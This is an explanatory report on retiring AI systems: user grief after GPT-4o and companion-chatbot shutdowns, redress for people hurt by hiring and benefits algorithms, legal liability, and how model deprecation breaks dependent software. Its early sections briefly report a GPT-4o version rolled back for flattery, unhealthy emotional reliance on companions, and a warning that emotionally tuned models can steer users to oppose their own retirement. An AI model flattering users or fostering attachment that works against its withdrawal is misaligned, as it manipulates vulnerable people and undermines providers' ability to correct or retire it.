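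Because nearly all of these people chose to post or to answer a survey, their accounts cannot show how common severe grief is. They do establish that it happens, show what people grieve for, and help explain how a badly handled ending adds to it.

A researcher who had only the posts about GPT-4o's removal could not tell whether it severely distressed 8,000 people or 240,000, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose 800,000 people used GPT-4o daily and its removal severely distressed 1% of them, or 8,000. If half of those 8,000 posted about it, along with 0.3% of the other users, about 6,400 people would post, close to the number of accounts that Wu found, and 63% of them would be severely distressed. Now suppose the removal severely distressed 30% of users, or 240,000, but only 1.7% of those posted, along with 0.4% of the rest. The number of people posting and the share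 of them in severe distress would be almost the same.

Users who did not post on the forum may have fared worse or better than those who did. Some may have been too unwell to post, while others may have felt relieved and left. OpenAI could have checked by surveying a random sample of the people who used GPT-4o in its last month.

### Whether distress is a reason to keep a model

People who want companies to keep such models available point out that the company encouraged users to become attached, charged them a subscription and then took the model away. Lai argues that a provider that gives a model a companion-like personality takes on obligations about how the relationship ends. Wu holds that a newer model has not really replaced an old one if users cannot carry on what they were doing with the old one.

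Others think the distress shows that the model was doing harm. OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 version of GPT-4o for flattery, and it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an earlier study of 582 Reddit posts in which Replika users felt they had to look after the companion's needs, as people do in some unhealthy human relationships. If this view is right, giving in to protest lets more people become attached and makes the eventual withdrawal harder.

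The first camp's best reply is that people grieve the loss of good attachments as well as bad ones. Replika users expected to mourn a pet even more than their AI companion, and few people would conclude from such grief that the pet had harmed them. And if GPT-4o did endanger vulnerable people, removing it suddenly could endanger them again.

Critics can answer that grief does not prove benefit either, and that people may misjudge how they would feel without the product. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for a day and others for two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment. But hardly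 anyone in the study was losing a companion. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and all had agreed in advance to stop for 40 dollars a week, knowing they would get it back.

A woman interviewed for Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a chatbot modelled on her former boyfriend. The chatbot made her cling to the past. When the Chinese company ByteDance closed the chatbot feature in its Doubao app in July 2026, she was overcome with grief and said she would gladly pay to have it back.

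Users' distress is good evidence of how much withdrawing a chatbot hurts them, so it should influence how a provider ends the service. But it doesn't reliably show whether they were better off with the chatbot, which is the question that divides the two camps. A provider that has already decided to retire a model could collect better evidence by removing it from randomly chosen groups of consenting users a few weeks apart and comparing their sleep, loneliness and contact with other people. Everyone would still lose the model, and the random assignment would affect only when. The provider should exclude from the study anyone the model appears to be putting in danger.

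### Choosing how to end it

An abrupt shutdown is right when the chatbot is giving dangerous advice and the provider cannot quickly contain it, as with Tessa. In other cases the evidence favours a gradual shutdown. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, a warning before the end of an immersive AI conversation reduced feelings of loss, especially among the more attached participants. A provider can begin by closing the service to new users, which prevents new attachments without affecting existing users. It can then shorten the time allowed each day, as Character.AI did.

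Withdrawing a chatbot slowly also has disadvantages, because it prolongs any harm the chatbot is doing and gives users time to hope. After analysing about 800 Reddit posts, Poonsiriwong and colleagues concluded that people who thought a loss was reversible kept trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final tended to accept it. A summary in the same paper also lists repeated repair attempts under permanent losses, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest. Still, a provider should say plainly whether the service is ending permanently. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 gave users a reason to expect that protest would work again the following February.

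No study has compared different warning periods for a real closure. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026), an account of one autistic woman's six months with a Replika companion, proposes 30 days' notice, access to older versions and support for grief. A provider could instead base the notice period on how long its users need to prepare. For example, Woebot's two months would cover a six-week wait for a therapist, but OpenAI's 15 days would not.

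Referring users to human help matters most for therapy chatbots and for products that minors use. After Replika's update, the volunteers who ran its Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. The company should have done this itself, inside the app, on the day of the change. Before naming a service, a provider needs to check that the service will still be open and can take more callers. The provider should also word the offer carefully, because about 13% of the #keep4o posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded. Someone who used a chatbot to write stories needs the drafts more than a hotline.

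Letting users export their conversations costs a company little. Woebot did it, and so did Dot, a small companion app that gave users a month to download their data, according to *Personalized AI companion app Dot is shutting down* (Perez and Zeff, 2025). An export preserves the words but not the behaviour of the model that wrote them. When Doubao let users transfer their characters to a sister app, one user found advertisements there and a character that easily slipped out of its role. An archive can also prolong the cycle of failed repairs. One Reddit user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept loading old conversations into new systems and watching the companion "glitch, and die again". An export is still worth offering, because users can delete a file they don't want, whereas nobody can restore a history that the company has erased. The download should stay open for some weeks after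 the chat closes, for people who missed the announcement.

Keeping the old version available for a while is the most expensive choice, and it is unsuitable if that version is causing the harm. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, keeping the old version available reduced mourning by about a quarter. GPT-4o's return gave paying subscribers another six months with the model, longer than any warning period in the table. But they learned the closing date only 15 days ahead, so they could not use most of that time to prepare.

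## Correcting past hiring and benefits decisions and settling claims

Closing a chatbot mainly affects its current users, but an organisation that drops a hiring or benefits algorithm also has to deal with the people affected by the algorithm's past decisions. Most owners in the study by Johnson and colleagues let those decisions stand, and most paid nothing to the people harmed.

### Hiring tools whose rejected applicants got no second look

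In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) based *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The models learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

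It is unclear how much the tool affected real candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the ratings to decide whom to approach and then judged those people in other ways. A woman whom recruiters passed over because of her low rating would still have lost a chance at a job.

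Amazon kept a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and set up a new team to try automated screening again. No public record shows that it reconsidered anyone. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that Amazon had screened rejected résumés again, and Frimpong found no published review of what went wrong. Some of the people affected may not have been applicants, because the team also wanted the software to search the web for people worth recruiting. If Amazon had kept applicants' low-rated résumés, it could have given them to recruiters again without the star ratings.

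HireVue, an American company whose software assesses recorded video interviews, withdrew only the software's facial analysis. Until 2020 its algorithms used applicants' facial movements, such as smiles and frowns, to help predict job performance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue announced the removal of facial analysis a year after that complaint (EPIC, 2021). According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (2021), the company had dropped the feature in March 2020, ten months before telling the public.

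HireVue's chief data scientist explained in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) that visual analysis added little once the software had analysed an applicant's words. The chief executive told SHRM that visual analysis was no longer worth the public concern. By then HireVue had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers, though the company did not say how many had involved facial analysis. Zuloaga wrote that HireVue had removed the feature from "new assessment models", which leaves open how long customers kept using older ones.

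Neither account mentions reassessing past candidates. HireVue could easily have removed the facial component, rescored the interviews it still had, and told employers which candidates had moved into a higher group. If facial analysis added almost nothing to the scores, few candidates would have moved, and publishing the number would have supported the company's explanation. HireVue instead published an outside audit, which found that its assessments worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered one typical assessment for early-career applicants, so it could not show which candidates the facial analysis had wrongly held back.

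### Whether a vendor is liable for screening

Applicants have brought few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, partly because many never learn that an employer used one. The most important American case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

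Workday argued that US employment discrimination laws did not cover a software vendor. Those laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did more than apply each employer's criteria, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. It made no difference to her ruling whether a person or a program rejected them.

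Judge Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool would not know this, so they would have no intent to discriminate. If the vendor were not liable as their agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Her ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, and a court at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

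In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, which each person has to opt into. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants could base their age claims on disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a June ruling let claims under California law go ahead and also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability or illness. In July Lin refused to let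 Workday appeal the March ruling immediately.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and a modest bias would not show up in what applicants remember. Workday's stronger point is that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not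 analyse age, which was missing from the case data. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Much of this dispute is about records. Applicants cannot know whether a program scored them, but vendors and employers can if they kept the logs. Under the plan for notifying applicants, Workday was to give an outside administrator a list of employers that had used its AI features since September 2020, including common misspellings of their names. The list would identify employers where a program might have scored applicants, but would not show whether it had scored a particular person.

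Test results can be just as hard to obtain. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a June 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. Privilege lets companies test their products and get frank legal advice on the results, but it can also keep the best evidence of whom a tool disadvantaged from those people.

### Decisions that owners reversed or paid for

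In a few cases governments or exam boards did reopen decisions or pay. The table sets them beside the two hiring tools.

| System | People or decisions affected | Time to withdrawal | What the owner reversed | What the owner paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Not public | Up to three years, 2014 to early 2017 | Nothing on record | Nothing on record |
| HireVue's facial analysis | Not public | Dropped in March 2020, announced in January 2021 | Nothing on record | Nothing on record |
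| A-level grades, England, 2020 | About 39% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed | Four days after results came out | Every grade below the teacher's | No general compensation |
| Dutch childcare-benefit fraud algorithm | About 26,000 families in the 2020 inquiry; about 40,000 recognised parents by 2025 | About six years, 2013 to 2019 | Fraud findings and debts | €30,000 per family, and more for larger losses, from the state |
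| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 people | About four years, 2015 to 2019 | A$1.76 billion in debts, of which it had collected A$751 million | A$112 million in 2021 and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025, from the federal government |
| Arkansas home-care algorithm | Hundreds or more | About three years | Future assessments, but not past cuts | $460,000 to three plaintiffs, from the state |
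| Idaho disability-care budgets | About 4,000 people | About six years, 2011 to a 2017 settlement | Cuts to individual budgets | Care at the original budgets, from the state |

English schools could not hold A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that predicted each school's spread of grades, mainly from its past results, and assigned those grades to students by rank. A strong student could therefore lose a grade because their school had weak past results. For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

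The government could reverse the results within four days because it already had a teacher's grade for every student. Each student received the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. The correction disadvantaged other people, because the share of entries with one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and popular university courses had more qualified students than places. A student who had lost a place on results day could regain the grade and still have to wait a year to start.

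In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied the aftermath of the withdrawn grading algorithm in Bangladesh, where students also take British A-levels. In 47 interviews over more than a year, they found lasting effects on institutions, relationships and individuals. The algorithm had shaped even the replacement grades, because teachers had produced them as inputs for it. The study does not establish how common these effects were across the 160 or so countries where students take A-levels, but it shows why replacing a result does not restore the situation before the algorithm.

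The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare-benefit claims for investigation. Frimpong notes that the model treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials also caused harm by applying an all-or-nothing rule, under which a small error, such as a missing signature, could require a family to repay a whole year's benefit. Correcting only the model would have left that rule in place for everyone officials chose to investigate in some other way.

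In December 2020 the Dutch government promised €30,000 to each wronged family, and individual assessments for those who had lost more. Parents had to apply and officials had to examine each case, so redress for some has taken longer than the algorithm was in use. The lump sum gave families money before the state had calculated their exact losses, but it could not undo the worst of those losses, the removal of children from their homes by youth-protection services. Frimpong, citing Amnesty International, reports more than 1,600 such removals among the affected families.

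Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt-recovery scheme, used arithmetic rather than machine learning. It divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging spreads those earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing. People had to find old payslips to disprove such debts. The government conceded in November 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public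 inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The refunds were simpler than Dutch redress because the government knew whom it had billed and how much it had collected, and could pay people without asking them to apply. Compensation was harder to resolve. The A$112 million settlement of 2021 came to less than A$300 a person. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. An owner that settles before the facts are public may have to pay more compensation when they emerge.

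In the two American home-care cases, relief depended heavily on who was part of the lawsuit. Arkansas paid three plaintiffs an average of about $153,000 each, while Johnson and colleagues report that hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing. Paying 200 more people at that rate would have cost about $31 million, which gives a state a strong reason not to look for them. The Idaho case was a class action, and the settlement protected the budgets of everyone in the class. Restoring a budget pays for future care, but it can't replace the baths or meals that a disabled person missed in the meantime.

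### Who pays

The deployer is usually the easiest party to sue, because it made the decision and the affected person knows its name. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that, since 1 October 2026, has barred employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defense against discrimination claims. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing but does not have to.

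A claim against the vendor can address a fault that affected many deployers. *Mobley* will help settle when American discrimination law allows such claims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective program, including one who suffers medically recognised psychological harm, will be able to claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive does not cover discrimination or a wrongly refused benefit, so it would not have helped most of the people in the table.

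A deployer that has to pay may be able to recover the money from its vendor under an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. Vendors often cap the amount. Suppose an employer pays €80,000 a year for a screening program, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and the employer settles a discrimination claim for €1.5 million. The employer would still have to pay €1.42 million itself. Before ending a contract, a deployer should check whether the indemnity continues afterwards, how soon it must report a claim, and whether the vendor has enough money to pay.

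Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. An organisation that switches off a system in June and cancels its policy in July may therefore have no cover when an applicant sues in September over a decision the system made in May. It can usually buy an extension for late claims, but only around the time the policy ends. It should also check the exclusions, because since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

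### Claims that outlast the product

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Visitors to the airline's website could no longer find the chatbot the week of the ruling, but the airline was still liable for what it had told Moffatt 15 months earlier.

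Lawsuits over harm a feature allegedly caused can continue after a company withdraws it. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The company ended open-ended chat for minors that November. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

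The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with GPT-4o. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but this does not resolve the families' allegations, which concern how OpenAI designed and tested the model and what the model wrote while in use. The removal could make those allegations harder to test unless OpenAI keeps a working copy.

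In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure, such as withdrawing a product, to prove negligence or a defect. This helps reduce the fear managers sometimes have that withdrawal will look like an admission of fault. Plaintiffs may still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. Withdrawal also limits future claims, because a product that has stopped running cannot cause new harm. A company that keeps a dangerous product in service to protect its legal position is likely to make that position worse.

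### Carrying out a look-back

A look-back is a review of the decisions that a faulty system influenced. It should start before the organisation knows how many people are owed something, because deadlines for appeals and lawsuits may already be running. The organisation should first stop the old decisions from causing more harm, for example by pausing debt collection. It should also appoint one person to run the review and give them a budget.

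Frimpong's protocol for withdrawn systems includes preserving outputs and decision logs, providing an appeals channel and naming an officer responsible for remaining harm. Frimpong concedes that organisations following it would produce evidence that others could use against them. Few are likely to volunteer, so Frimpong suggests that regulators or large customers make the protocol a condition of a licence or contract, with some legal protection for those who report failures in good faith. That protection should cover the act of reporting and leave affected people free to claim compensation.

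The reviewers should then find every decision for which staff could see the system's output, not only those in which staff remember relying on it. Amazon's recruiters, for example, may have believed that the tool's star ratings did not influence them. For each decision the reviewers need the person's name and contact details, the date, the version of the system, its inputs and output, and the final result. If the logs are missing, the organisation can publish the dates and the types of decision affected, and invite people to come forward.

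If the system followed a fixed rule and a correct rule exists, the organisation can rerun the cases with the correct rule, as American transplant programmes did when they corrected waiting times. Sometimes the data for a correct calculation is missing. Robodebt, for example, used annual tax figures, which could not show what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. In such cases, the organisation should cancel the debt or restore the benefit unless it has other evidence, because it chose the faulty method and has more resources than the person affected.

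To correct past hiring decisions, human reviewers should reassess applications without seeing the old score or result. The employer should mix in some successful applications so that the reviewers don't know which people it rejected. A sample can show whether a full review is worthwhile. Suppose an employer's software screened out 12,000 applicants. Reviewers reread 300 of the rejected applications and decide that 27 of them, or 9%, deserved an interview. That suggests the software wrongly rejected about 1,080 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 1,470. At five minutes each, reading all 12,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work to find them. If the reviewers had found none in the sample, the true number would probably be below 120, and a public invitation to request a review might be enough.

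The organisation should write to everyone whose case it reviewed, including those whose result stays the same, because they may disagree with the outcome. The letter needs to say in plain words that a program influenced the decision, what was wrong with the program, what the review found, and how to appeal. A letter may not reach people who have moved since applying, so the organisation should also try email and phone. It can agree not to rely on legal time limits that expired while people had no way of knowing about the fault. Otherwise, a long delay in notifying people could save the organisation money by letting claims expire.

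Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the original decision or the review. Appellants should be able to correct facts and add documents, but should not have to show how the algorithm worked. The person deciding the appeal needs the power to change the result. If someone else now holds the job, the remedy could be a guaranteed interview for the next similar vacancy. The employer should not dismiss the person it hired, who did nothing wrong.

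For benefits, the basic payment is the difference between what the person should have received and what they did receive, added up over the whole period, with interest. Losses that followed from the error, such as bank charges or an eviction, come on top. For a lost job opportunity, a rough formula is

payment = chance of getting the job in a fair process × extra value of that job

The extra value is what the person would have earned beyond what they earned elsewhere. In the hiring example, one in six interviewed applicants got a job. Interviewing another 1,080 people would not have created more jobs, so if they were as strong as the others, each would have had a chance of 400 in 3,480, or about 11.5%. If the job was worth €9,000 more than what they did instead, each person would receive about €1,030, and the whole group about €1.1 million.

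Working out individual losses takes time, and people who have lost an income may not be able to wait. The organisation can first pay a fixed minimum to everyone with a valid claim, as the Dutch government tried to do, and let those with larger losses apply for more. It should not require people to give up further claims in return for the minimum, since many will not yet know how much the error has cost them.

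## Retiring a model that other software depends on

An organisation that reviews old decisions may want to rerun the model behind them. If it rents that model through an API, it can do so only until the provider retires the model. Retirement also affects every product that sends requests to the model. Suppose Larkfield's program sends each referral letter to a large AI company's model, with a prompt to answer "urgent", "soon" or "routine". When the company retires that model, Larkfield has to switch to another, which will probably score higher on public tests but may still sort some letters worse.

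### Why a better model can break working software

Larkfield's programmers wrote their prompt by trial and error on the old model. A sentence they added to prevent one of that model's mistakes may confuse the new one. Researchers have tested how well prompts tuned for one model work on another, with mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers raised accuracy on chess puzzles and 16 lowered it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4% on a language-reasoning test. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts made for another model gained 1.3 points on average, compared with 3.5 for prompts made for the model itself. An old prompt will often work tolerably on a new model, but Larkfield can't know whether its prompt will without testing it.

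Changes in output format can do more damage, because another program usually reads the reply. If the new model writes "Urgent: please see within 24 hours", software built to read a single word may reject the answer or file the letter under a default category. The new model might also refuse a request the old one accepted, such as classifying a letter that describes an overdose.

Some requests written for the old model fail on its replacement. Anthropic's newer models, for example, reject requests that change the temperature, a setting for how much answers vary. Cost and speed change too, because providers charge by the token (a fragment of a word) and longer answers take longer to produce.

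Fine-tuned versions are the hardest to replace. Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on a customer's own examples. The training changes one model's weights and can't be transferred to another, so the customer has to repeat it on the new model. It can do that only if it kept the examples and the provider still offers training. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027, eight days after it stops letting existing customers start new training jobs through its self-serve platform. Many of those customers will probably have to rely on a longer prompt or change provider.

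### How much answers change between versions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of 900 public test questions 50 times, changing only the model name in the request. They called a question reliably better or worse if the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

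Xu and Wu compared three upgrades on three tests, and in all nine comparisons the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on olympiad mathematics, doing reliably better on 17% of the questions and reliably worse on 6%. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to change, so an easier workload would probably show fewer regressions.

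On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored surface formatting, so formatting explained almost all of the decline. Its answers on this test averaged 48% more tokens. Refusals were very rare, at most five in 15,000 answers, but the questions were harmless, so this result offers little reassurance to a company whose product handles questions about overdoses or computer security.

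Customers would like to know in advance which answers will get worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips, which are cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. In small open-weight models, they looked for warning signs such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities of possible answers. No sign worked for every task and every update. They also tried sending risky cases back to the old model, which a customer can do only until the provider retires it. Many of the signs also require access to a model's internal workings, which customers of hosted models do not have.

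A small change in the overall score is not reassuring either. *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of open-weight models, found more negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, when the new version was only slightly better overall.

### Fixed names and moving names

Every API request names a model, using either a fixed name that refers to one version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, or a moving name that refers to whichever version is newest, such as gemini-flash-latest. A product that uses a fixed name behaves much the same until the shutdown date, when every request fails. With a moving name it keeps running, but its behaviour can change on a day the provider chooses. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, and advises most live products to use a specific stable model.

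Google has also recently begun redirecting stable model names to newer models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's notices, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will also be redirected on 15 December, nine weeks after its release. Google warned that the replacement can use more tokens on complex tasks, and told developers to check their time limits. Redirecting requests keeps customers' software from suddenly failing, but a company that tested its product on one model may not notice that it is now using another.

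For a product like Larkfield's, a fixed name is the better choice, as long as someone watches the shutdown date. OpenAI publishes these dates in machine-readable form, so a program can check them daily. Larkfield can also run its tests on the newest model each month without showing anyone the results. A fixed name does not freeze the provider's servers and software, which caused Anthropic's three faults in 2025.

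### What the providers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for retiring models. So does Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service resells access to models from many companies. The table draws on OpenAI's current policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle*, and the rules of Google's developer service and of Google Cloud, its service for larger businesses.

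| Provider | Minimum notice | Life of models recently retired or due to close | Fine-tuned versions | Exceptions for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | About 12 to 30 months for text models | End with the model they are based on | Shorter notice for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | About 12 to 25 months | No rule in this policy | None written in this policy |
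| Google | 2 weeks for previews; earliest shutdown dates for some stable models | From 8 weeks to about 17 months | Developer service ended tuning in May 2025; Google Cloud blocks new tuning a month before retirement | None written in these rules |
| AWS, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Each model's description may give an earliest end date | Existing versions run until the end date; no new training once notice begins | OpenAI's exception applies to GPT-6.1 Sol |

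A customer should assume that every provider will make a safety exception to its notice period, whether or not the exception is written down, because few companies would keep a dangerous model running for 60 days to honour the notice. Notice periods also don't bind governments, and a government order led to the sudden suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5.

Anthropic gave only slightly more than its minimum 60 days' notice for the retirements it announced in 2026, although it had given much longer notice for some earlier ones. It gave 62 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which closed on 15 June, and 61 days for Opus 4.1, which closed on 5 August, exactly a year after the date in its name. For each current model, Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire the model, usually a year after release. Customers can plan better with this date than with the 60-day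 minimum alone.

OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which will close on 11 December. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although it promises six for general models in its policy. It gives no reason in its list of retirements. People who rebuilt their GPT-4o companions through the API last February will lose them again when GPT-4o closes.

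Google gave 11 days' notice before it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, less than the two weeks it promises for previews.

A customer who buys through a reseller has to follow the reseller's dates. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, emails its customers 14 days before a model is shut down, though it may adjust this to fit the provider's schedule. Once the notice period has begun, AWS can cut off a customer who has not used the model for 15 days, so a program that runs only at the end of each month could stop working long before the published shutdown date.

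Notices may also have to reach the users of software that depends on the model. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service for automating office work, that any of their workflows using the two models would fail. St Anne's would depend on Larkfield for a similar warning, so its contract should specify how soon Larkfield must pass one on.

### How customers use the notice

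Many customers switch models only after the old one has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for changes that moved a program off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim estimated that 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals.

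Among the late moves in the checked sample, 40% were repairs to a live product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and most of the rest were tidying up. On these figures, roughly a third of all moves, rather than 82%, repaired something that had already failed. The search terms included error messages, which may have inflated that share, and the study could not cover companies' private code.

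When requests to the retired model began to fail, some programs hid the failure from their users. One app for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A product that cannot reach its model should show an error and alert someone.

Kim concludes that the length of notice is the policy most clearly linked to whether customers move in time. The evidence for very long notice comes mainly from OpenAI's Assistants API, where customers had a year's notice and only 14% of the recorded moves were late. But those customers had to rewrite code, not just change a name, which may have made them plan. For Anthropic models with two to four months' notice, 79–98% of moves were late, and OpenAI models with six to eight months' notice did not do much better, at 59–97%. Longer notice gives careful customers time to test, but others will still miss the date.

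The typical program that used only prompts needed six new lines of code to switch models, while a fine-tuned one needed nearly 700. Only about 4.5% of the recorded changes mentioned testing the new model's answers. Just 8% of moves were to a different provider, so Kim argues that providers would lose little business by giving longer notice. They also lose little by giving short notice, because so few moves are to a competitor.

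### Testing a replacement

To test a replacement, Larkfield could collect 1,000 past letters whose correct priority doctors have agreed on, with the same mix as the letters hospitals receive. One hundred of them would describe signs of cancer. Larkfield would then run the old and new models on all 1,000 and compare their answers letter by letter.

| Letters | Number | Old model right | New model right | Newly wrong | Newly right |
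|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of cancer | 100 | 95 | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| All others | 900 | 805 | 875 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 930 | 40 | 70 |

The new model gets 30 more letters right, a gain of three percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 40 to 70 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the overall gain is probably real. But accuracy on the cancer letters fell from 95% to 55%. At St Anne's, which handles 400 letters a day, switching would mean 16 more mistakes a day on letters about possible cancer and 28 fewer on other letters.

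Larkfield can put this as a calculation. Let *w* be how many times worse it is to misjudge a cancer letter than another letter. The new model does more harm than the old one if

40*w* > 70

which is true whenever *w* is above 1.75. Few doctors would put it that low, so Larkfield should not switch with its present prompt.

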